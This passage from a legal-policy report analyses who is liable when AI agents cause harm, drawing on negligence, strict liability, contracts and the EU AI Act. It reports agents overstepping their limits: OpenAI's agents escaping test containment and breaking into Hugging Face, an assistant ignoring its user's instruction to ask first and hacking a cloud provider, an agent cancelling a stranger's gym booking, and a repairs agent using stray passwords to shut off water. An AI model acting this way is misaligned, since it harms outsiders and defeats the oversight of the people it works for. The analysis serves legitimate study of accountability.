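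Once OpenAI knew that its models had done this, it publicly acknowledged it. It has since published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. An answerable party is obliged to do these things, and OpenAI could do them without admitting legal fault.

**Negligence.** The barristers' blog considers how an English court would treat the same events between two English companies. It suggests that OpenAI might not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have spotted the weakness in its containment, just as Rylands did not know about the tunnels. OpenAI seems to argue that it underestimated what its models could do.

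Foreseeability should be the easier part of such a claim. A company that tests hacking skills in a closed environment does so because it can foresee what might happen in an open one. Damage to an outsider's computers is the type of harm the closed environment was meant to prevent, and under *Hughes* it does not matter that nobody predicted how it would happen. The harder issue is whether OpenAI took reasonable care to keep the environment closed. Hugging Face would also have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty. It was one of many companies that the agents might have reached, and IMDA's group doubted whether a firm that builds agents owes a duty to the whole world.

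The comparison with *Rylands v Fletcher* is close, because OpenAI had collected something likely to do mischief and tried to keep it in. If the rule applied, Hugging Face would not need to prove carelessness, which would help a claimant who cannot see inside the defendant's systems. But models that leave over a network have not escaped from land in any ordinary sense, so a court would have to extend the rule. The UK Human Rights Blog recognises a case for extending it but considers this unlikely, because negligence will cover most of the reported incidents. There may also be a claim for trespass to goods, though no English court has yet applied it to someone who got into a database by accident.

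American authorities have taken other routes. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive and told the company to preserve every record of the incident. The Next Web's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes such a notice as the standard first step before a lawsuit. The states also asked about any earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they wanted the company to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

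California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. California wants a court order changing the company's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to foreseeability throughout, although the suit is not a negligence claim. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". These seemingly contradictory statements are consistent if the first concerns the type of harm and the second concerns how it came about.

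California's version is also stronger than the Singapore group's, because it does not rest on unpredictability alone. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks, tested them without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. If California proves this, it will hardly need to argue that all surprises are foreseeable.

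OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted by Boone). This has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it may hurt the company on foreseeability, since a reasonable laboratory would expect a problem that every major laboratory has met. However, what the industry knew in November is not evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

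### How one incident makes the next foreseeable

Fletcher's mine flooded twice, and after the first flood Rylands could no longer say that nobody knew about the tunnels. A post on the UK Human Rights Blog makes the same point about AI. Even if the July breach was unforeseeable, the publicity may make later escapes foreseeable, and a company that lets one happen may be negligent.

This is why the states asked about earlier break-ins. According to Smalley, California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents before July would be strong evidence that the breach was foreseeable, while later ones would count against OpenAI only in judging its response to the next breach. Incident records should therefore include both when each incident happened and when the company learned of it.

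How much a firm can learn from one accident again depends on how it describes the accident. If the software firm concludes from the valve accident that "our agent may shut the water off in Flat 3", it can block the agent's access to that valve but still be unprepared for an accident with a boiler next month. If it concludes that "our agent uses passwords it finds", it should expect trouble with every customer who has an old mailbox. A court looking back will probably prefer the broader description, so the firm would be wise to adopt it before another accident happens.

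The UK taskforce thinks that a software firm that has issued updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This seems to penalize careful firms and give them an incentive not to issue updates. A&O Shearman answers that this incentive is weaker than it looks, because a court may find a duty anyway, and failing to issue an update could then be the breach. Failing to update also makes an injury more likely.

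The law does not expect everyone to learn of an incident at the same time. A developer should know what its own tests have shown, and a firm that sells agents should presumably follow reports of what other firms' agents have done. For an assistant marketed to the general public, IMDA's group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", who can hardly be expected to read incident reports. The same accident can therefore be foreseeable to the developer in March and to the software firm in June, but never foreseeable to the property manager.

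If the software firm warns its customers that agents have used old passwords, the next such accident becomes foreseeable to them too, and some of the liability may move to them. That is reasonable when the customer can act on the warning, for example by clearing out the mailbox, but much less so when the supplier sends a list of 300 incidents and keeps selling the same product.

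## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Deciding that a harm was foreseeable doesn't settle which company should have prevented it. Most proposals for dividing responsibility start by assigning it to whoever knew of the danger and had the power to prevent it. IMDA's working group would look at each party's control, access to information and closeness to the people using the system. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses a similar rule from economics, under which liability falls on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. This rule usually makes the company that supplied the agent liable, because a user may be unable to tell that the agent has a defect and could not repair it anyway.

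As the valve accident showed, however, different parties often have the knowledge and the power. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. Taken literally, this would mean that no one was accountable in the valve case. To avoid this, either those who know must tell those who can act, or those who can act must have a duty to find out.

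Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility falls on whoever accepts something and acts on it, because they could have refused. A model only returns text, so in his view the owner of the agent that acts on the text is responsible for the action. The user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service and, by agreeing to its terms and conditions, becomes responsible for using it safely.

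Burgess is right about the software firm, which connected a model to a mailbox and a browser and could have put a check between them. His argument is much weaker for users, because someone who can refuse to buy a product cannot necessarily prevent what it does. He also concedes that people often accept terms "with only half a thought".

A business user can more fairly be held responsible for how it chose and supervised the agent. Gabison and Xian draw on American rules that make employers liable if they carelessly hire or supervise someone who then harms a third party. By analogy, the property manager should have checked what the repairs agent could do before letting it use the firm's mailbox, but would not have needed to know how the model worked.

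### Alice's assistant

IMDA's group applied these ideas to the midnight booking. Alice uses a personal assistant that Company Y built on another firm's model. The assistant operates a computer much as she would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. She gives it a link to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as buying something or opening private data that she has not authorised.

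Z's service is down for maintenance on the night of the booking. The assistant can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers to get it. Z loses money through the extra downtime, and some of its other customers lose money to identity thieves.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; tell Y where this fails |
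| Tool provider | The software that carries out the clicks and typing | Keep it working and secure; perhaps block some actions |
| Company Y | The assistant's design, tools and approval steps | Test whether it obeys instructions and stays within the law; add safeguards if it does not; let users supervise it; disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | The task, her instructions and whether she watched | Tell the assistant when to ask; perhaps monitor it |
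| Z | Its own security | Take industry-standard precautions, as the group assumed it had |
| Z's other customers | Where they kept their documents | Nothing |

The group disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some members would make it responsible only for general risks such as invented facts, bias and data leaks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that nobody has more control over how the model behaves. Alice's case supports the second view. Her assistant disregarded an instruction to ask first. The same model might do that whether it was booking a class or a plumber, so the developer could have tested for it without knowing anything about Alice.

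The tool provider's software carried out the model's commands as given. Whether it should have blocked them may depend on how the break-in happened. For example, if the assistant used a website already known to be harmful, the provider could have blocked that site.

Company Y had the widest choice of precautions, but the group could not say how many would have been enough. The more decisions a designer leaves to an agent, the easier it is to argue afterwards that the designer should have specified more. It was also unclear whether Y owed a duty of care to strangers such as Z. One argument for a duty is that companies sell these products in large numbers, and people expect them to keep fixing weaknesses after the sale.

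Alice did more than most users would. The group questioned whether she also had to watch the assistant. It might do something unexpected at any moment, so she would have to watch it constantly, which would be a heavy burden and defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. Even if her instructions were imperfect, better ones might not have helped, because the assistant's written reasoning suggests that it considered her instruction and then disregarded it. Carelessness that made no difference to the outcome would not make her liable.

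Agents were already using Z's systems, so Z may not be purely a victim. The group asked whether such firms should guard against agents, for instance with tests that block automated visitors, and thought the answer might depend on whether the firm knew about the agents or wanted them there. If Z's security had been poor, Z might recover less money and might itself owe something to its customers.

A claimant would then have to prove whose failure caused the break-in, though the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions may all have contributed. Some members thought it nearly impossible to prove a fault in training, because nobody can say how many examples are enough for proper training. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault simply because a self-driving car ran a red light. Whittaker reports the UK taskforce's view that English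 courts may ask whether a company "materially contributed" to the damage, even if nobody can show that the damage would not have happened without that contribution. Both approaches make it easier to hold someone liable, but neither determines how much each company should pay.

The group concluded that the break-in might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. In that case, nobody would be liable in negligence, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses. The rule about knowledge and power would not assign responsibility either, because no one failed to use the knowledge or power they had.

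The group did not decide who should bear such a loss, but suggested considering what each party had disclosed, who benefits from the agent and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. All three factors favour Z's other customers, who received no warning, got nothing from Alice's assistant and did not rely on it. The choice between Alice and the companies is less clear. She wanted the class, but the companies earn money from many users and can spread an occasional loss among them.

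### The gym waiting list

The Australian fitness-class booking mentioned at the start, which ABC News reported in August 2026, is a real case much like Alice's. A man named Andrew had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to Anthropic's Claude and asked it to book a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relies on the ABC's reporting, the agent discovered that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether it could move him to the top, and it replied that it had already cancelled the place of the person who was first.

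Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it could not. The booking system checked whether users had authority to make a reservation or join a list for someone else, but not whether they could cancel another person's place. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them.

The accounts disagree about whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Andrew asked to move up, which affects his share of the responsibility. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the removal after the request. The Next Web places it before, while the agent was testing what the system would allow. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that Andrew asked for something that no legitimate feature could provide. That criticism is fair if the request came first, although asking whether something is possible is not quite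 the same as ordering it. If the removal came first, the request cannot have caused it. A log with reliable times would show the order, so an advance assignment of responsibility should name someone to keep one.

Responsibility probably divides differently here than in Alice's case. Andrew put the agent together himself instead of buying a finished assistant from a company like Y, so he was the deployer as well as the user. He also works for a company that sells AI products, so we can reasonably expect more of him than of Alice. The booking system's supplier also seems more at fault than Z, because it left out a basic check.

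Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system. He said this depends on what the user authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the country on cyber security, responded to the incident with advice for individuals and online services. Individuals should give agents only low-risk tasks and review what they do. Online services should look for weaknesses and check who is making each request. These precautions are sensible, but the notice contains no advice specifically for model developers, who can reduce the problem for many users at once.

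### Settling it by contract

Companies can agree on much of the division of responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong, and Whittaker reports that the UK taskforce sees no special difficulty in applying contract law to AI. Gabison and Xian explain that suppliers may want a contract because they can't anticipate how customers will use an agent and don't want to accept a risk they can't measure. However, legislators and courts must first make clear who would be liable without a contract, or the parties won't know what they are bargaining over.

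The software firm and the property manager could use several kinds of term:

- **Warranty:** a promise that something is true. The firm might promise that its agent cannot log in with passwords the customer did not supply. If the agent does so, the customer can claim without proving carelessness.
- **Indemnity:** a promise to cover someone else's losses. The firm might agree to reimburse the manager if a neighbour sues over something the agent did.
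- **Cap:** a limit on how much one party can owe the other.
- **Right of reversal:** permission to cancel a deal that the agent made. The plumber has to agree to this beforehand, and it can undo a booking but not an interrupted dialysis session.
- **Disclaimer:** a statement that a party does not accept responsibility for something.

A cap on liability may make a generous indemnity worth little. Suppose the manager pays £3,000 a year for the agent, and the software firm promises a full indemnity but caps its liability at one year's fees. If the patient wins £60,000 from the manager, the firm reimburses £3,000 and the manager bears the other £57,000. The software firm can face a similar shortfall. If it promises its customers £60,000 of cover but can recover only £5,000 from the developer, it will bear £55,000 of a loss that may have begun with the model.

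In Alice's case, Company Y's terms made users responsible for whatever the agent did. An invented clause that goes a little further shows how a supplier can move the risk:

> The Agent may take unexpected actions. The Customer is responsible for all actions of the Agent and will reimburse the Supplier for any claim arising from them. The Supplier's total liability to the Customer is limited to the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

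The first sentence of the clause gives the customer only a general warning. The second requires the customer to indemnify the supplier. If the clause is enforceable and the patient wins £60,000 from the software firm, the firm can recover that sum from the property manager. Because of the cap, the manager could recover no more than £3,000 from the firm, even if the firm had designed the agent badly. The manager had the least power to prevent the accident, but a small business buying a standard product can rarely negotiate the terms. The software firm may have accepted a similar clause from the developer for the same reason.

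IMDA's group asked whether disclaimers should have limits, so that a company cannot escape responsibility for an outcome merely by warning that it could happen. In England and Singapore, a business already cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions have to be reasonable. The group also thought developers should not overstate how reliable their agents are and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

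Because of privity, none of these clauses can take away the patient's right to sue, but the companies can give him an additional right. Since 1999, English law has allowed the parties to a contract to let an outsider enforce one of its terms. The software firm and the manager could therefore make an enforceable promise to compensate injured neighbours, though neither company has much commercial reason to do so.

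The group thought a disclaimer could still affect outsiders indirectly, by influencing whether a company owed a duty of care or how far that duty went. That is reasonable for a customer who has read the disclaimer, but hard to justify for a neighbour who never saw it.

### What the EU's AI Act assigns

Legislators can assign duties that companies cannot bargain away, as the EU has done in its AI Act. Under the Act, the property manager is the "deployer" of the repairs agent. The developer is a "provider", and the software firm normally is too, because it sells the agent under its own name. People who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers, so Alice would have no duties under the Act.

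Many of the duties most relevant to the property manager do not apply yet. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing the Act, including its rules on disclosing and labelling AI, but not the more consequential rules for high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

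| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | Everyone the Act covers | Now |
| Document how a general-purpose model was trained and tested, and inform firms that build on it | Developer | Now |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, guard against misuse and report serious incidents | Developers of the general-purpose models that pose such risks | Now |
| Disclose certain AI interactions and label AI-generated content | Providers and deployers, depending on the case | Now |
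| Show that a high-risk system is safe before it goes into use | Provider of the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Follow the instructions, supervise competently, check input data, monitor, keep logs and suspend the system if risks emerge | Organisation using a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The duties on systemic risk are relevant to agents because, as SBS News reports, the European Commission counts loss of control among those risks. Companies that fail to comply can be fined millions of euros or a percentage of their worldwide turnover.

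The categories fit agents badly, however. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, but an agent that chooses its own means can enter a regulated activity without anyone intending it to. The high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water. The software firm's agent took control of a building's water, but because the firm sold it to book plumbers, it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027.

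The information that developers must pass on may not help much either. Reed and colleagues point out that it describes the model in general rather than the risks of a particular use. For example, a developer has to document known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The software firm would receive a general account of the model, which might not mention stray passwords.

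Most of the duties on users concern process. An organisation must have a system for monitoring its AI but does not have to guarantee that the AI will do no harm. The duty to suspend a system that seems dangerous is stricter, but it would not have saved the patient, because the agent shut the valve in seconds while the manager was away. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulators may check only whether a company has completed each required step. Such a check can confirm that a test took place, but not that it was the right one. The Act also leaves compensation to other laws.

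### Bringing knowledge and control together

The simplest remedy is to make companies pass on the limitations they know about. IMDA's group suggested that developers disclose gaps in a model's ability to follow instructions, how often it asks for confirmation, and any tendency to meet goals in ways nobody wanted. The software firm can't act on a general warning that agents are unpredictable. But if the developer reported that its model, when told to ask first but unable to reach anyone, went ahead in 14 of 2,000 tests, the firm could make its agent stop whenever nobody answers.

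Disclosure works best for flaws that somebody has already found and is willing to share. Reed and colleagues add that customers have to know what to ask for and suppliers have to understand why the customers need it. Disclosure does little about dangers that arise only when the parts are combined, as with the valve.

Another remedy is to make one party primarily responsible and let it recover contributions from the others. Data protection law already assigns primary responsibility in a similar way, because the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must answer for the processing. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this defence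 because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

This rule is easy for victims to understand, but people disagree about which party to choose. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible because it controls the setting in which the AI acts, while taking account of what its suppliers contributed. They are thinking of organisations such as banks, which have compliance staff. The same approach would be harsh on a small property manager, and harsher still if extended to someone like Alice. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy the models bearing a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

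For products like the repairs agent, the firm that put the agent together is usually the better choice to pay first. It selected the tools, probably holds the records and can change the product. But one serious injury could bankrupt a small software firm. IMDA's group suggested choosing the party that pays first by its financial capability or its proximity, and in the valve case these criteria favour different companies. The software firm could still pay first if it had to carry insurance and the developer agreed to cover claims above the policy's limit. Whether the patient must first prove that someone was at fault is a separate choice.

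Reed and colleagues want to extend regulation up the supply chain to companies whose decisions create risks for the user. One way is through contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already requires financial firms to make the companies that run their IT promise to disclose developments that could materially affect their service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. This requirement has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers, which presumably gives small firms protection they could not have negotiated alone. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about their systems' unexpected actions, because such actions are hard to predict.

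A stronger approach is to regulate the supplier directly. Under a British scheme introduced in 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and practise managing incidents. The scheme could cover a developer whose model many banks use, but it would not help with a shut valve, because it deals only with risks to the financial system. Reed and colleagues also warn that foreign governments may object to such rules, that different countries' rules may conflict, and that regulators may lack the expertise to use what suppliers tell them.

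These remedies work better together. Disclosure gives the software firm a chance to prevent an accident, and regulation can reach a developer that would otherwise refuse to disclose anything. Neither compensates the patient, so someone still has to be responsible for that.

### An assignment for the repairs agent

If the software firm wants to relaunch its repairs agent after the valve accident, it could first agree with the developer, the browser tool's supplier and each property manager on who is responsible for what. Under that agreement, the software firm would be the contact for any injured outsider and would keep records of what the agent did, which permissions it had and who changed them.

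| What happens | Who must guard against it | Who pays first | Who bears the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores an instruction to ask first | Developer tests for this and reports how often it happens; software firm makes the agent stop if nobody answers | Software firm | Developer, if it did not test or hid the results; otherwise software firm |
| The agent logs in with a password that nobody supplied for the job | Software firm blocks such logins | Software firm | Software firm, with a contribution from the developer if it knew its model did this and kept quiet |
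| The browser tool malfunctions | Tool provider tests and repairs it | Software firm | Tool provider |
| The agent books the wrong plumber or overspends | Property manager sets the limits; software firm enforces them and arranges a right to cancel | Property manager | Software firm, if its controls failed; otherwise property manager |
| The manager widens the agent's permissions and harm follows | Software firm explains the specific danger and records the change | Software firm | Property manager, up to a cap, if it could have acted on the warning; otherwise software firm |
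| The agent does harm of a kind that nobody listed | Software firm watches for unfamiliar behaviour and can stop the agent | Software firm, through its insurance | Software firm and developer, in shares agreed before launch, unless the records show that one was at fault |

The last row goes further than negligence law, which would give the patient nothing if every company had taken reasonable care. It would take effect only if the companies promised payment in a form he could enforce, or if a legislature required it. The software firm might pay 60% and the developer 40%, but such shares would be negotiated rather than based on blame. If the developer refused to accept a share, the software firm would know before launch that it carried the whole unlisted risk, and could raise its price, buy more insurance or give the agent less to do.

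## Choosing between liability for fault and liability without fault

A software firm that agrees to pay for harm the agreement does not list, however careful the firm was, has accepted a form of strict liability. The choice between strict liability and negligence determines who bears the loss after an accident. It also affects how much the firm lets its agent do without approval, because a firm that pays for accidents has a reason to estimate their cost before it sells the agent.

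### How the rule affects autonomy

Suppose the firm can sell one of two versions of its repairs agent. In the supervised version, a person approves any action involving a building's equipment or someone else's account. In the autonomous version, the agent acts alone, and customers pay more for it. Suppose also that the firm takes every precaution a court would expect with either version. The figures are invented.

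| Pounds a year | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's earnings before compensation | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Harm to other people that care cannot prevent | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| What the firm keeps if it is liable only for negligence | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| What the firm keeps under strict liability | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Net benefit to society | 95,000 | 80,000 |

A careful firm that is liable only for negligence pays for none of this harm, so it sells the autonomous version and earns an extra £20,000. Other people suffer an extra £35,000 of harm, which leaves society £15,000 worse off. Under strict liability the firm pays for the harm, so it earns more by selling the supervised version.

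The firm may choose supervision even if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. If it expects to pay a share *q*, it keeps 100,000 − 5,000*q* with supervision and 120,000 − 40,000*q* without, so supervision is more profitable when *q* is above 20/35, or about 57%. Strict liability could therefore fail if only half the victims claimed, since the firm would keep £100,000 from the autonomous version and £97,500 from the supervised one. How easily victims can prove their claims may matter as much as which rule the legislature picks.

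### Whether choosing autonomy can itself be careless

The example assumes that a court would ask how carefully the firm ran the autonomous version, but not whether it should have sold that version at all. Economists call the first a question of care and the second one of activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for taking it.

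Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, argues that AI developers benefit from the same distinction. If an AI causes harm through behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they can't do so without substantial risk to others. An American court has likewise held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

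If courts follow this reasoning, a negligence rule can also lead the firm to choose supervision. A judge could find that supervision would have cost the firm £20,000 and prevented £35,000 of harm, so selling the autonomous version was careless. The firm would then expect to keep only £80,000 from selling that version. But the judge would need reasonable estimates of both figures, and the firm would hold most of the evidence.

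The argument also depends on what people regard as normal. Ramakrishnan points out that society accepts the risks of driving but has not accepted the release of potentially dangerous AI. This is convincing when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, but less so when an office agent skips a confirmation prompt, as thousands of other agents do every day. If unsupervised agents become as ordinary as cars, juries may come to treat the decision to use one like the decision to drive.

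### When the example changes

Strict liability looks best in the example because all the benefits go to the firm. Suppose the autonomous agent also stops leaks at night, saving neighbours £30,000 a year in flood damage. Society now gains £110,000 from the autonomous version and £95,000 from the supervised one. Under strict liability the firm would still choose supervision, because it pays for harm to neighbours but cannot charge them for the floods the agent prevents.

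Ramakrishnan considers benefits of this kind a central reason to prefer negligence. For example, a model that can find security flaws may help attackers but help defenders more, and a court applying negligence can weigh the harm against the benefit. In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis, Herbosch (2025) accepts the problem but would correct it outside liability law, with insurance schemes or public subsidies. In the flood example, any subsidy above £15,000 for the autonomous version would be enough. Injured people have a reason to report their losses, but nobody records the floods that didn't happen, so a firm that claims such benefits should have to produce evidence for them.

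Strict liability can fail when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the autonomous version's £40,000 of average annual harm comes from a 1% chance each year of a £4 million disaster, and the firm is worth £500,000. It can lose at most £500,000, so its average liability is only £5,000 a year. It would keep an average of £115,000 a year from the autonomous version, so strict liability would no longer give it a reason to choose supervision.

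Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer facing ruin can protect itself by being careful. In one example from the article, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster and has three safety programmes to choose from. The table's last two columns follow from those figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average total cost to the developer under strict liability | Average total cost to society |
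|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which is the worst of the three for society. Negligence would improve on this, because if courts excused any developer that ran the advanced programme, that programme would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the basic one.

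Ramakrishnan also expects negligence liability to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures that incentive is too weak. The programme costs $200 million even if it removes all liability. If a court insisted on the comprehensive programme, a self-interested developer would go back to the basic one, because the advanced one would no longer protect it from liability. Liability alone can't make a company take precautions that cost more than it stands to lose. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators must also have the power to check developers' precautions before anything goes wrong.

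**Victims who can reduce their own losses.** Suppose the £40,000 of harm falls on the property managers who bought the agent, and that they could cut it to £10,000 by spending £2,000 clearing out their mailboxes. If the firm must compensate them whatever they do, they have no reason to clear the mailboxes, and the firm will sell only the supervised version. If careless managers lose their compensation, they will clear them. The firm can then sell the autonomous version, pay £10,000 in compensation and keep £110,000. After subtracting the managers' £2,000, the gain to society is £108,000, compared with £95,000 from the supervised version.

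The dialysis patient is in a different position because he did not know the agent existed. Making him bear part of the loss would not prevent any accidents.

### Proposals for strict liability

Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI, such as a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool, from people who have no choice, such as a cyclist hit by an AI-driven car. Herbosch calls whoever chooses to rely on the system the "deployer" and treats everyone further up the supply chain as a single "developer". In the valve case, the property manager would be the deployer, and the software firm would be part of the developer.

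Herbosch favours strict liability towards customers for complex applications such as self-driving cars. Where people choose to rely on a system, well-informed customers would avoid bad products, which could remove much of the need for liability, but developers cannot fully describe a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Careless customers would receive less compensation. They would have to take more care as developers told them more about a system's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits well.

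Outsiders such as the cyclist could claim against both the developer and the deployer. Herbosch at one point calls strict liability necessary for both, but in the final scheme rejects it for deployers as too inflexible. A court would instead ask whether the deployer's decision to rely on the agent was reasonable, given what the developer had disclosed. The scheme fits the repairs agent well. The software firm, which decided how much the agent could do alone, would pay without proof of fault, while the property manager would pay only if it had ignored something it knew.

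Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would extend to advanced AI the strict liability that American courts impose for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. AI companies say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no safeguard is perfect. Porcaro argues that, by their account, advanced AI also carries a risk that care cannot remove. A victim might then collect the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it, without a jury having to decide what counts as careful AI research.

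Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved the category of abnormally dangerous activities for those that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas hacking more often causes financial loss and data theft. State legislatures could extend the category, but they would need a narrower definition than "advanced AI". Drivers are generally liable only for fault, even though driving carries risks that care cannot remove. Blasting is dangerous every time, while the same language model may do anything from summarising a lease to breaking into a server. The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger for an agent with hacking skills and open internet access than for everything such a model does.

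Holding users fully liable is also harsh, because the property manager could owe the patient his entire loss even though it had no way of knowing what the agent would do. That may be fair to the patient, but it gives the least incentive to the companies best able to prevent a repeat.

### Caps and other limits

One of the two main worries IMDA's group had about strict liability was that it might have no clear limit. An AI agent may harm people almost anywhere, unlike a reservoir, which floods the land around it. Firms might stay out of a market in which they could owe unlimited sums.

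The other concern was carelessness. Users might take less care if someone else always paid. Developers that invested in testing should have fewer accidents and so pay less, but when an accident did happen, they would be liable on the same terms as developers that did not invest in it. Some members thought that careful developers deserved no credit for their testing in such cases, since they had released their agents knowing that agents are unpredictable.

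The group discussed several ways to limit strict liability. Each would leave out some victims.

| Limit | What it would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on payments | Lets firms and insurers calculate the worst case | A low cap makes unsupervised use profitable again |
| High-risk uses only | Spares firms whose agents do routine work | A firm sells its agent for booking plumbers, and the agent then takes control of a water supply |
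| One or two steps from the agent | Stops claims from spreading indefinitely | In Alice's case, a one-step limit might cover cloud provider Z but not the customers whose identities thieves stole |
| Sales to consumers only | Protects the buyers least able to negotiate | The repairs agent's buyer is a business, so the patient would have no claim |

In the two-version example, a cap of £20,000 a year would leave the firm with £100,000 from the autonomous version and £95,000 from the supervised one. Any cap below £25,000 would make the autonomous version more profitable. A legislature setting the cap should therefore consider what firms gain from removing supervision, as well as what they can afford.

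Limiting strict liability to high-risk uses makes sense if the law defines risk by what an agent can access rather than the purpose its maker sells it for. A list of agents that can control water, power, money or medical equipment would have included the repairs agent as soon as it had a browser and a mailbox full of passwords. Its maker could have avoided strict liability by removing that access.

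### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Legislators and judges could also keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a claimant would first show that an AI had behaved in a clearly flawed way. It might have done something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or something that users or outsiders could clearly expect it not to do. A jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence about its testing or design. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

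Courts already make a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur*, when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from carelessness. One practical reason to extend it to AI, according to Ramakrishnan, is that a claimant may struggle to find an expert who is both able and willing to testify. Most of the expertise is inside a few companies, and many outside experts used to work for those companies, may still own shares in them, or may need their permission to test models.

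One objection to liability without fault is that claimants would stop investigating. When they have to prove carelessness, their lawyers uncover internal documents that inform regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good case bear the burden of informing the public. Claimants would also still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of bad conduct raises the damages. Families suing OpenAI over suicides already allege that the company rushed a chatbot to market.

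A more serious problem is that the inference weakens as the incident rates of careful and careless firms get closer. Suppose half the repairs agents on the market come from careless firms, and those agents misuse passwords in 50 of every 100,000 jobs. If careful firms' agents do so in 10, careless firms account for five out of six incidents. If careful firms' agents do so in 40, careless firms account for only five out of nine. The doctrine is therefore weakest for the surprises that care does little to prevent, which are also the ones that most worried IMDA's group. A firm that proved it had been careful would still owe nothing, and the patient would bear the loss.

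### The EU's Product Liability Directive

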